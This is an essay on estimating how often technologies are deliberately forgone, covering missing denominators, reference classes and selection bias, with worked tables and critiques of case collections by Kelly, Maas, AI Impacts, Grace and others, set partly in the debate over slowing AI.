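# Estimating how often technologies are deliberately forgone: selection effects and the missing denominator

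## What a base rate of technological restraint is and why people want one

Technological restraint occurs when people who could pursue a technology decide not to develop it, not to deploy it, or to stop using it. For example, the United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, and several governments have started work on nuclear weapons and then dropped it. A base rate of restraint would be the share of cases, within a defined group of technologies, in which people held back. Forecasters use a base rate as a starting estimate for a new case, before they look at its details.

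Nobody has a reliable figure for how often technologies are deliberately forgone. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, the researcher Matthijs Maas in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) and AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* have all collected cases, but a rate also requires a denominator.

### A count and what to divide it by

A rate is the number of cases in which an outcome occurred (the numerator), here restraint, divided by the number of cases in which it could have occurred (the denominator). People who hear only a numerator tend to react as if they had heard the whole rate. Scott, in *The Denominator Problem in Statistical Evidence*, gives the example of a consumer device whose batteries have caused fifty fires. If the company sold 5,000 devices, one in a hundred caught fire and the device is too dangerous to keep at home, but if it sold 50 million, the figure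 is one in a million. The statistician Frederick Mosteller called counts like this "numerator-only data" in his autobiography, and Cook (2010) used the phrase as a title.

The two counts also have to match. As Scott points out, the denominator should count opportunities for the event to happen, so for fires that start during charging it should count charging sessions, and a device still in its box has had none. Similarly, nobody had a chance to hold back from a machine that nobody knew how to build or that nobody wanted. The denominator for restraint should therefore include only technologies that were feasible and tempting, where temptation means the gain an actor could expect to capture for itself by going ahead.

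The reference class is the group of cases that a forecaster compares a new case with, and it supplies the denominator. There is usually more than one candidate. A forecaster could compare a new weapon with all earlier weapons or only with the few that promised a decisive advantage, and the two classes would probably give different rates.

The cases people notice may also reflect a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way people learn of cases is related to how those cases turned out. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on selection effects, explains the idea with a fishing net. Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, and concludes that the pond has no small ones, although the net could not have held a small fish. The chapter also retells a Francis Bacon story in which a man in a temple looks at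 pictures of sailors who made vows to the gods and survived shipwreck. He asks where the pictures are of those who made vows and drowned.

Technologies that people built leave factories, patents and users, but one that people turned down may leave only a memo in an archive. Maas argues that this makes restraint look rarer than it was, since people remember the weapons that arrived and the treaties that failed, while proposals that came to nothing end up in footnotes. That seems right about casual memory, but someone compiling cases of restraint has the opposite problem, because they look for refusals and have no reason to record the far more common occasions when people went ahead.

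### Who wants the figure

Much of the present argument goes back to *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems (Joy, 2000). Joy worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could copy themselves, which would let small groups do the kind of damage that had once taken a state. He thought defensive shields would be about as dangerous as the things they defended against. He saw "relinquishment" as the only realistic option, by which he meant giving up certain lines of knowledge to hold back technologies that people judged too dangerous.

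To show that this was possible, Joy pointed to the American decision to abandon biological weapons. By his account, the country was safer without them because they would take enormous effort to create but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. International conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed. But his essay also describes the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the United Nations never adopted, and the US Senate's rejection of a treaty banning nuclear tests. These examples include both successes and failures, with no way to tell which are typical. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000), which held that the developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight.

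Since 2022 the dispute has returned, mainly about AI. Advocates of slowing AI, such as Grace (2022) in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argue that people have often held back valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics, so doing it again would not be extraordinary. Opponents, such as Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the prominent debates about AI's future are better understood as disagreements about the history and future of technological change than about AI itself. A good count of how often technologies are forgone would make it harder for both sides to pick only the examples that suit them, though it would not settle a philosophical disagreement.

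People who write policy proposals need the figure too, and some admit they don't have it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an "Off Switch", the capacity to find and shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. It concedes that history has no perfect analogy, partly because the comparable cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, and relies instead on the observation that the world has sometimes coordinated, as it did on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) assumes that arms control has worked and will continue to work, but grants that this may be wrong. The question also matters for policies short of a complete halt. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a government that wants only to slow or steer AI development needs largely the same monitoring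 as one that wants to stop it, and almost any lasting restraint depends on rival states being able to verify each other's conduct.

### Why a rate and not a good argument

History provides a check on judgements reached by studying a new technology directly and working out who gains from it and who could verify a ban. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this direct approach the inside view, and his own experience is the standard example of the risk of relying on it alone.

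In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls then asking the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox had just given an optimistic estimate like everyone else, but he realised that about 40 percent of those teams had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway, and the book took eight more years.

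Fox's second answer is an outside view, a prediction based on what happened to others in the same position rather than on the plan. The economist Bent Flyvbjerg turned this into a forecasting procedure, which he describes in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The forecaster identifies a class of similar past projects, establishes how outcomes were distributed across that class, and places the new project within the distribution. The method is useful where people have reasons to fool themselves or others. Rail projects in his data cost on average 44.7 percent more than their planners had forecast, and the forecasts had not improved in seventy years. Arguments over whether a dangerous technology can be stopped are similar in that the participants often want a particular answer and reach it by imagining in detail how events would go.

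The method's proponents acknowledge its limits. Kahneman says that the near-perfect match in his own case was surely a fluke, and that a base rate is only an anchor, which the forecaster should adjust for what is special about the case. Flyvbjerg warns that an outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that the right reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. A base rate of restraint is also harder to estimate because Fox could answer from his knowledge of the other teams, including the ones that gave up, but nobody has that kind of knowledge of the world's technologies.

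### Three rates that people confuse

"How often does restraint work?" can mean at least three things:

- **(a)** the share of feasible, tempting technologies that went unbuilt by choice;
- **(b)** the share of attempts at restraint that succeeded;
- **(c)** how long restraint lasts once it is in place.

The first two can differ greatly in the same history. An invented example has 2,000 feasible and tempting technologies. For simplicity, each attempt at restraint concerns one technology, and people build everything that nobody tries to stop.

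| | Unbuilt by choice | Built | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Somebody attempted restraint | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Nobody attempted restraint | 0 | 1,950 | 1,950 |
| All technologies | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Rate (a) is 40 out of 2,000, or 2 percent. Rate (b) is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. What connects them is the share of technologies that anybody tried to stop, which is 50 out of 2,000, or 2.5 percent:

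(a) = (b) × share attempted = 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.02

In this world, attempts at restraint are rare but usually succeed. It would be badly wrong to cite the 2 percent as evidence that a campaign against a particular technology is hopeless, or the 80 percent as evidence that society can be trusted to stop most of what it should.

For a technology that people are already trying to restrain, (b) looks like the more relevant number. However, people may tend to attempt restraint where they expect to succeed, for instance where the temptation is weak or a substitute is available. If so, an 80 percent success rate among those attempts would be too optimistic for a hard case that they had so far avoided.

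Some of the public disagreement seems to come from confusing these. Grace writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies", which is a loose claim about (a) because she begins with machines that nobody would want. The failed bans that Barnett and colleagues list, such as those on exporting industrial machinery and strong encryption, are evidence about (b). Both could be correct, but neither a list of refusals nor a list of failed bans gives a rate until somebody counts the rest of the cases.

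Rate (c) is a length of time, so it does not compete with the other two, but it affects how to interpret them. According to Barnett and colleagues, American restrictions on encryption collapsed within five years. Grace notes that the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. If half of the 40 successes in the table came undone within thirty years, an observer who checked soon after each attempt would put (b) at 80 percent, while one who waited thirty years would put it at 40 percent. Which figure is right depends on the purpose of the restraint. Ten years may be plenty for someone who wants time to make a technology safe, but useless to someone who thinks nobody should ever build it.

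### Forty cases and no denominator

Suppose a researcher has found 40 cases of restraint and, improbably, everyone accepts all of them. To get rate (a), the researcher has to divide 40 by the number of technologies in the reference class. If the class holds 100 technologies, say the large strategic programmes that governments seriously considered, the rate is 40 percent and restraint is common among governments. If the researcher also includes commercial products that some firm could have profited from, and the class grows to 2,000, the same 40 cases give a rate of 2 percent and restraint is rare.

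The usual situation is worse than either, because nobody knows how many technologies belong in the class. Without that number, the forty cases can't be turned into a rate. They show that restraint happens, but not whether it is common.

Finding more cases of restraint helps less than one might hope, because ten more would raise the numerator by only a quarter, while the choice between the two classes above changes the rate by a factor of twenty. The error could also go in either direction. For example, the class of 100 might have left out 60 technologies. If people had quietly forgone all 60, they would count in both the numerator and the denominator, and the rate would rise from 40 percent to 62.5 percent (100 out of 160). If people had built all 60, the rate would fall to 25 percent (40 out of 160).

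A better estimate has to be built in order. The first step is to define a forgone technology, because without a definition two people can disagree about whether the same cancelled project counts. The second is to choose the reference class, which determines the denominator. Only then is it worth searching the record, both for technologies that people pursued and for those they gave up. The estimator then has to allow for time, because some restraint has ended and some is still in force. The last steps are to estimate how many cases the search missed, and then to combine the corrections and give the result as a range.

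## Look first at the counts that exist

At least four people or groups have searched history for technologies that somebody turned down. Their totals range from three carefully studied cases to about 160 candidates. The totals differ mostly because they were looking for different things, so an estimator should check what each one counted before using its total.

### What each searcher was looking for

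Kevin Kelly's count covers the longest period. For *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), a post on his blog The Technium, he looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the last 1,000 years. He counted only official injunctions against a specific technology by a culture, a religious group or a nation, and left out bans by individuals and small localities. He found about 40, including bans on crossbows, guns, electricity, cars, bathtubs, blood transfusions and the internet. He concluded that prohibitions are rare and hard to enforce, and that they only postpone a technology, because whatever one place bans will thrive somewhere else and eventually return.

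Nearly everything Kelly names is in ordinary use today, partly because he searched for injunctions. People usually ban a specific technology once somebody is using it. A defence ministry that shelves a weapon at the design stage issues no injunction, so Kelly's search would miss that decision. He mostly found groups trying to hold out against something the rest of the world was adopting.

Matthijs Maas searched for much more than bans. In a forum comment, Maas described an ongoing survey of technological delay, restraint and abandonment with about 160 candidate cases, many of which he said needed much further analysis. He also gave each case a subjective rating for how strong the restraint was. His 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog presents a sample:

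- The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a nuclear bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never left the drawing board.
- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon.
- A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early version of the internet.
- English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

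Some of his other entries are hard to call restraint, such as the flying shuttle, which weavers went without for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. Maas concluded that people tend to underestimate how often restraint happens. He thought his own survey might also undercount it, since it could include only publicly documented cases.

The research group AI Impacts searched more narrowly, for cases in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to other people. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing, then chose promising ones to study. By October 2023 the results page, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, listed three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect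 volunteers. The page puts the value of geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, and that of the forgone nuclear power at $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year. It also lists 11 "plausible" cases, from airships to dietary restrictions, that the group had not investigated. Three more entries, including AI winters (slumps in AI research), are under a separate heading for valuable technologies that people failed to pursue for other reasons.

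AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from the three cases studied. The main one is that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable regulation backs them up. Its biggest doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted. Releasing covid vaccines two months sooner would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have made any more money. It could not determine whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

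Grace's list is the least formal of the four, and she presents it that way. It has ten entries, most of which also appear on the AI Impacts page, and she says she had no time to review many others that might belong. She included technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value and whose progress or uptake looked drastically slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics. This test is easier to pass than Kelly's or AI Impacts', since a technology can be in commercial use and still be progressing or spreading more slowly than it could. Fracking, for example, is on her list. She concluded that deliberately slowing technologies is commonplace.

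Grace also gives an example of slow progress that was not due to restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If neglect alone can delay such a valuable drug by eleven years, it may also explain some of the delays on these lists, even where an ethical debate was going on at the same time.

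Several other lists give examples without attempting a total. Morrison (2025) includes thalidomide and asbestos among "banished technologies", though people gave both up only after they had done great harm. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites American regulation of everything from nuclear fission to hair styling. An unsigned web page, *Is Technology Inevitable?*, lists DDT and biological weapons alongside the Texas super collider, a physics project cancelled because it cost too much. *Efficacy of AI Activism* is more systematic, with six case studies and two to five hours of historical research on each. It found that protest had helped to restrain several technologies, but the cases were chosen to answer a question about protest, so they are not a representative sample of technologies.

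### A newer count that has a denominator

The most recent count covers AI systems, and it does have a denominator. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a crowdsourced database of AI incidents and controversies for systems that organisations had abandoned. The database had 2,109 entries in October 2025. In 143 of them, the field for the developer's response contained a word such as "suspension" or "scrapped". The researchers read those entries and removed the ones that did not involve an AI system or an actual abandonment, which left 91, or 4.3 percent of the database.

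The 4.3 percent figure does not measure rate (a), the share of technologies forgone. A system usually enters an incident database by causing trouble in public, so the database will rarely include one that a company dropped in a planning meeting. Organisations had deployed 77 of the 91 systems before abandoning them. The figure also counts individual systems rather than technologies, and a company that withdraws one chatbot has not forgone chatbots.

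Chappidi and Singh knew that the database leaned towards deployed systems, so they also surveyed practitioners. Twenty-eight people described 40 systems. They said their organisations had abandoned 12, had continued with 5 that they thought should have been dropped, and had been right to build the other 23. The abandoned share is 30 percent, about seven times the database figure. But the survey specifically asked for abandoned projects, so this isn't a rate of restraint either.

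The database and the survey suggest different reasons why organisations drop AI systems. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 abandonments in the database, but came up in only 3 of the 17 survey cases that people had abandoned or thought they should have. Difficulties in development, such as poor data or a model that did not work well enough, came up in 14 of those 17.

The table compares the five counts with the three rates.

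| Collection | Cases | (a) Share of technologies forgone | (b) Share of attempts that succeeded | (c) How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly in The Technium | About 40 official bans | No denominator | No; he leaves open whether bans worked while in force | Partly; durations of finished bans only |
| Maas | About 160 candidates | No denominator | No count of failed attempts | Durations for some cases |
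| AI Impacts | 3 investigated, 11 plausible, 3 other | No denominator | No count of failed attempts | Dates for the 3 investigated cases |
| Grace | 10 entries | No denominator | No count of failed attempts | Dates for a few cases |
| Chappidi and Singh | 91 abandoned AI systems | 4.3 percent of recorded incidents, which is a different quantity | No | No; they left out systems that came back |

### Forty is not few and 160 is not many

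Kelly treated his total as evidence that prohibition is rare, while Maas offered his cases as a reason to think restraint more common than people suppose. Neither conclusion follows from the number of cases, because that number depends on three things at once:

cases found = opportunities × rate of restraint × share of cases the searcher finds

An opportunity here is a case that would have met the searcher's definition if people had held back. Suppose Kelly's definition gave him 4,000 opportunities, people held back in 2 percent of them, and he found half of those cases. He would have 40 cases, but he could also have found 40 if there were far fewer opportunities and people held back at a much higher rate.

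Now suppose that Maas's looser definition gave him 16,000 opportunities, with the same 2 percent rate and the same half of the cases found. He would have 160. So Kelly and Maas could have studied the same history, with exactly the same rate of restraint, and still have come back with totals that differ by a factor of four. (All the inputs are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, and some of Maas's candidates would probably drop out on closer study.)

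Kelly supports his reading by writing that it is hard to think of "anything else that has occurred only 40 times in 1,000 years". But this compares the number of bans with the number of years, and the relevant comparison is with the number of chances to impose a ban. He also says that technology took several hundred years to change for much of the period, so there may not have been many new things to ban.

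His conclusion is still probably right in a limited sense. Any reasonable list of the last thousand years' inventions would have many thousands of entries, so unless he missed nearly all the bans, society-wide bans are rare compared with inventions. But nobody has ever had a reason to ban most inventions, so a low rate across all of them is very weak evidence of how often societies ban the dangerous few that the argument is about.

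Maas's claim that restraint is "more common than we think" compares the true rate with what people believe, and he measured neither. If most people assume that restraint never happens and the true rate is 1 percent, he is right, but pessimists about restraint are only slightly wrong. He also argues that the record of restraint is better than one would expect from actors following their rational interests. That would be a stronger finding, but it needs a prediction of how many technologies such actors would have given up, and he doesn't provide one.

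One entry in his essay has both a numerator and a denominator. He writes that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Historians can make this count because there are few enough countries to check each one. But the result is a share of national programmes. In a count of technologies, nuclear weapons would be a single case, and would count as built because some states did build them.

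### Choosing cases by their outcome

A longer list would not solve this problem if it still contained only refusals. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome the researcher wants to explain. Such a list cannot be used to estimate how often restraint occurs, because restraint always makes up 100 percent of its cases. Less obviously, selecting cases this way also undermines conclusions about causes.

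Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how this happens in research on economic growth. Scholars asking why some developing countries had grown so fast often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped economies grow.

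Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. The relationship disappeared, with repression accounting for about 7 percent of the variation in growth and the slope slightly negative. Slow-growing countries, which nobody had been studying, had repressed their workers just as often.

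She also showed that a researcher can make the same mistake without choosing cases directly by their outcome. When she looked only at East Asian countries, repression seemed to explain 56 percent of the variation. East Asia had grown unusually fast, so choosing that region was nearly the same as choosing countries for their fast growth. Someone collecting cases of restraint could make this mistake by studying only technologies that caused famous controversies, since a technology that nobody stopped may be less likely to be remembered as controversial.

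The same problem affects claims about why people hold back. Suppose a researcher lists 40 forgone technologies and finds that 30 of them drew public protest before they were forgone. This list can't show whether protest works, because it leaves out the technologies that people built, and some of those may have drawn protest too. The table assumes that people built 960 technologies and gives two possibilities.

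| | Protest preceded 720 of the 960 built | Protest preceded 96 of the 960 built |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forgone, among technologies with protest | 30 of 750 (4%) | 30 of 126 (24%) |
| Forgone, among technologies without protest | 10 of 250 (4%) | 10 of 874 (1%) |

If the figure is 720, technologies that met protest were just as likely to be forgone as those that didn't, but if it is 96, they were about twenty times as likely. The researcher's 40 cases are the same in both columns, so studying them further can't show which column is correct.

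AI Impacts' conclusion about social norms is open to this objection, since people resisted the technology in all three of its cases. Its nuclear case does provide some contrast, because it compares Italy, which banned nuclear power, with France, where building plants is much more acceptable. The summary also mentions the Soviet Union's biological weapons research, which the government carried out in secret although others widely regarded such work as unethical. In that case the norm existed but did not prevent the work. A few dozen more cases like it would test the theory better than the same number of refusals.

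Geddes suggests how to look for them. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued, mainly from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, that foreign military threats set off revolutionary crises. To test this, Geddes took Latin American countries with the social structure Skocpol's theory required and checked what happened in the twenty years after each serious defeat in war. Of the eight defeats, only Bolivia's was followed by a revolution, while Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a defeat. She didn't consider this a final refutation, partly because she had not chosen the countries at random. In the same way, a researcher who thinks that scientists' taboos stop technologies should list the taboos first, and only then find out which of the technologies were built.

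### What a list of refusals is good for

The lists are still useful against the claim that people never give up a technology they could profit from, because one sound counterexample is enough to refute it and no denominator is needed. Grace was partly arguing against a similar assumption, that slowing a technology down would be "a radical and unheard-of move", and her list is a fair answer to it. For this purpose, one well-documented case in which somebody could have built a technology, stood to gain from it and still declined would be better evidence than 160 candidates that need further analysis. Such a case would not refute Kelly, who accepts that bans happen and denies only that they last.

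Lists can also support comparisons among the cases on them, even when they are too biased to answer other questions. Geddes allows for this when she writes that a sample chosen by outcome can explain only differences within the sample. A collection of bans might show why some lasted longer than others, provided the collector didn't leave any out because of how long they lasted, but it can't show why societies ban things. Maas's ratings could similarly help someone find what the strong cases have in common that the weak ones lack. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that disputes over bias often stall because the two sides disagree about which outcome is under study and what to compare it with.

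The other use is to suggest mechanisms. Geddes thought that studies of this kind were ideal for working out in detail how something happens, and the restraint collections contain several ideas that would be hard to reach from first principles. AI Impacts noticed that regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they have a reason to refuse even very valuable technologies. It also found that a small scientific community can keep a subject taboo for years. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the topic rose more than twentyfold within about two years. Maas's sawmills suggest that a law that does not exist can deter investors if they believe it does. Researchers could test each of these hypotheses on technologies that went ahead as well as on those that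 did not.

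## Decide what counts as a forgone technology

France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy had shut all four of its nuclear plants by 1990, and Austria forbids them. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power, treats it as a resisted temptation in some countries and not in others. That is sensible for a case study, but anyone counting technologies has to classify nuclear power as either forgone or not, and two people could reasonably classify it differently.

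A usable definition specifies how far the technology got, who held back, for how long, why, and how much they stood to gain by going ahead.

### The five choices

People can turn a technology down before anyone has studied it, after studying it, after building it, or after using it for years. Geoengineering, which here means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, stopped early. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) on geoengineering, a companion to the nuclear study, reports two attempts since 2010 to run outdoor experiments, and neither experiment took place. Germany used nuclear power for decades and closed its last plants in 2023. If "forgone" means never used, only geoengineering counts. Restraint as defined earlier covers both cases, since it includes decisions to stop using a technology. Recording the stage is still worthwhile, because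 closing a power station and refusing to find out whether something works are very different decisions.

The count also depends on whether a refusal by one firm or state is enough, or whether everyone able to go ahead must hold back. No state has built a bomb close to the 10 gigatons that Edward Teller planned, so his design meets even the strictest standard. Vaccine challenge trials do not meet it, because the British government committed about $44 million to a covid challenge trial in October 2020, as Kahn (2020) reported in *U.K. drug trial will deliberately expose young people to coronavirus*. Several covid vaccines later won approval without such a trial.

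A minimum duration is easy to write down but arbitrary. In the United States, apart from two reactors begun in 2013, nobody has completed a reactor on which construction started after 1978. The delay to covid vaccines was much shorter. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that challenge trials would have brought licensing forward by one to eight months. A ten-year minimum therefore includes the American reactors and excludes the vaccines, even though the same estimate puts the cost of the vaccine delay at 720,000 years of life or more. (Restraint that lasted a long time and then ended needs separate treatment.)

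The existing definitions differ most on motive. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay includes both the Vietnam-era weather-control programmes, which treaties ended, and the French hovertrain, which was abandoned because of conflicts of interest among the state elite. AI Impacts requires concern about harm to others, so its definition could include weather control but not the hovertrain.

The remaining choice is how tempting a technology must have been to count as forgone. A working shield against nuclear missiles would have given the United States an enormous advantage. A 10-gigaton bomb would have added little for a country that could already destroy any city with a smaller one, so forgoing it is weak evidence that people can resist a technology they badly want.

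### Fifteen cases and five filters

Maas gives a few words of description for each case, which is enough to see what a strict definition does to a list like this one. The table below codes fifteen of the cases, which means assigning each to a category by a written rule. To pass all five filters, a case must meet these conditions:

- somebody who knew of the technology and could have pursued it decided not to, or decided to stop;
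- at least one whole country held back;
- the restraint lasted ten years or more;
- concern about harm, or a treaty, was at least part of the reason;
- somebody could have expected a large gain from going ahead.

The motive codings are based on Maas's wording. Maas does not put a value on the gains, so the last column is a judgement based on what each technology was for. A question mark shows a doubtful coding, and a dash means the case had already clearly failed.

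| Case | Decision | Whole country | Ten years | Concern about harm | Large gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle before 1733 | No | – | – | – | – |
| Early neural networks | No? | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| US Strategic Computing Initiative | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| Early Soviet long-range missiles | Yes | Yes | No | – | – |
| English mechanised sawmills | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Early American electric cars | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
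| French hovertrains | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| OGAS, the Soviet computer network | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | Yes |
| Project Westford | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | Yes |
| Teller's 10-gigaton bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | No? |
| Radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | No? |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No? |
| Weather control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? |
| Nuclear ramjet cruise missile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
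| Space-based missile defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes |

The Strategic Computing Initiative was a ten-year programme to build "machines that think". DARPA, the American military research agency, cancelled it in the early 1990s, but others in the country continued to work on AI. Project Westford put half a billion copper needles into orbit to secure American radio communications. The investors who avoided sawmills were afraid of breaking a law, not of hurting anyone.

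The next table shows how many cases remain after each filter, first with the current codings and then with every doubtful coding reversed.

| Filter applied | Cases left, first coding | Cases left, doubtful codings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 15 | 15 |
| Somebody decided | 13 | 14 |
| A whole country held back | 12 | 13 |
| Ten years or more | 11 | 12 |
| Concern about harm | 4 | 6 |
| Large gain | 2 | 5 |

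The first coding leaves the ramjet missile and space-based missile defence. The reversed coding leaves OGAS, Westford, Teller's bomb, radiological weapons and weather control. No case is on both lists, so none of the fifteen passes all five filters without a doubtful coding. The count ranges from zero, if every doubt is settled against restraint, to eight, if every doubt is settled in favour of it.

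The motive filter removes the most cases, seven of the eleven that reach it. Reordering the filters would change how many cases each one removes, but not the final count. Maas gives no specific reason in the essay for four of the seven cases removed here. If archives showed that concern about harm helped stop OGAS and Westford, the final count would rise from two to four.

Even a stated reason may not settle whether a technology was deliberately forgone. Maas attributes the end of several American missile-defence projects, including Excalibur, to concerns over risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts, which was also looking for cases of restraint, lists Excalibur among technologies that people failed to pursue for other reasons, though it had not investigated the case.

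### "It never would have worked"

Historians can usually date a cancellation, but finding out why it happened is much harder, because the people involved may have had several reasons, disagreed among themselves, or announced a reason that wasn't the real one.

Maas warns in the Verfassungsblog essay that when a state decides against an important technology because of its risks, its cost or moral objections, later observers may see that nobody built it and conclude that it was probably never viable. They may also conclude that the state had realised this and would have raced ahead if it had seen a chance. Anyone who codes the case that way removes real restraint from the numerator. Maas accepts that in some cases the decision makers did think the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, but adds that they may have been wrong.

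This mistake is easy to make because restraint can itself make a technology look unworkable. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), where the AI Impacts summary of three case studies described earlier first appeared, Rick Korzekwa explains that nuclear plants at first became cheaper in the normal way, with each doubling of total capacity cutting the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants and try fewer new designs, so they learned less about how to build plants cheaply. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

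A coder who asks why American companies build so few reactors today will find that reactors are too expensive, and may record cost as the motive. But they are expensive partly because of earlier decisions that were strongly influenced by fear of accidents. A similar circularity arises with geoengineering, where opponents of experiments argue that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, although showing this would require experiments.

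It would help to know what the people who made the earliest decision believed, but finding out can take a lot of work. The nuclear study does not determine why American regulators became so strict. Activists may have intended to slow nuclear power down, or the regulator may have had no incentive to see plants built. To tell which, someone would have to investigate the motives of individual members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1960s and 1970s.

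### Electric cars and atomic gardening

A coder can also make the opposite mistake by noticing a prejudice or public fear around the time a technology declined and assuming it caused the decline. Readers have challenged two well-known examples on these grounds.

Maas writes that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then declined because people came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. One reader found the masculinity explanation deeply implausible and suspected that batteries were the reason, citing a chart that shows battery energy density rising about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. Another replied that the two explanations are hard to separate, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and had no hand crank.

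In *On the gendering of the early American electric car* (2025), the economic historian Josef Taalbi tested the cultural explanation with advertisements from 1900 to 1919. Taalbi found that manufacturers first aimed electric cars at businessmen and family men, and turned to women in response to a falling market share. Taalbi's article for general readers, *Electric cars were once marketed as 'women's cars'*, reports that the share of electric cars aimed at women rose from 22 percent in 1900–1904 to 77 percent in the 1910s. So the feminine image can't have started the decline. Taalbi thinks the image mattered later, when electricity became cheap and electric cars still did not come back.

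The evidence doesn't support the reader's battery theory especially well either. In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) found from data on more than 36,000 car models that the slow spread of electricity grids had a key effect on which technology manufacturers chose. They estimate that grids arriving 15 or 20 years earlier would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports that electric cars might have reached 68–79 percent of the market if the grid had arrived twenty years earlier. Taalbi and Nielsen add in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles* that electric cars averaged about 90 miles on a charge in the 1910s, and that they cost more than petrol cars but not relative to their performance.

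These estimates are counterfactual, and Taalbi acknowledges that there is no consensus. Mom (1997), drawing on European and American archives, argued that a satisfactory explanation has to differ by period, place and type of vehicle. Masculinity, weak batteries and missing power lines are all unrelated to concern about harm, so the electric car fails the motive filter in the strict definition above whichever explanation is right. The dispute does matter under a looser definition that counts cultural rejection as restraint, and anyone using one should at least mark this case as doubtful.

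The other example is atomic gardening, in which breeders expose seeds or plants to radiation and look for useful mutations. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a post about technologies stopped by regulation or taboo, listed it among nuclear technologies that people had proposed but not developed. A reader objected in the AI Impacts comments that most Texas grapefruit and Californian rice comes from varieties produced this way. The reader argued that the method had never dominated plant breeding because it takes so much labour. Almost all mutations are useless, and someone trying to raise yields might plant a million seeds without finding a good one. The author struck out the example.

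The historical evidence mostly supports the reader. *Quickening nature's pulse* (Hamblin, 2015) draws on the archives of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promoted the method worldwide, and shows that many of the agency's own advisers were unconvinced. In January 1960 the British radiobiologist R. Scott Russell wrote to the agency that picking out the few valuable mutations was usually "a formidable task". The Cambridge plant breeder G. D. H. Bell told it that the method was more an interesting experiment than a way of producing better crops. Most breeders thought nature already supplied plenty of varieties and preferred to cross those. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines had collected several thousand varieties and saw little reason to make more with radiation.

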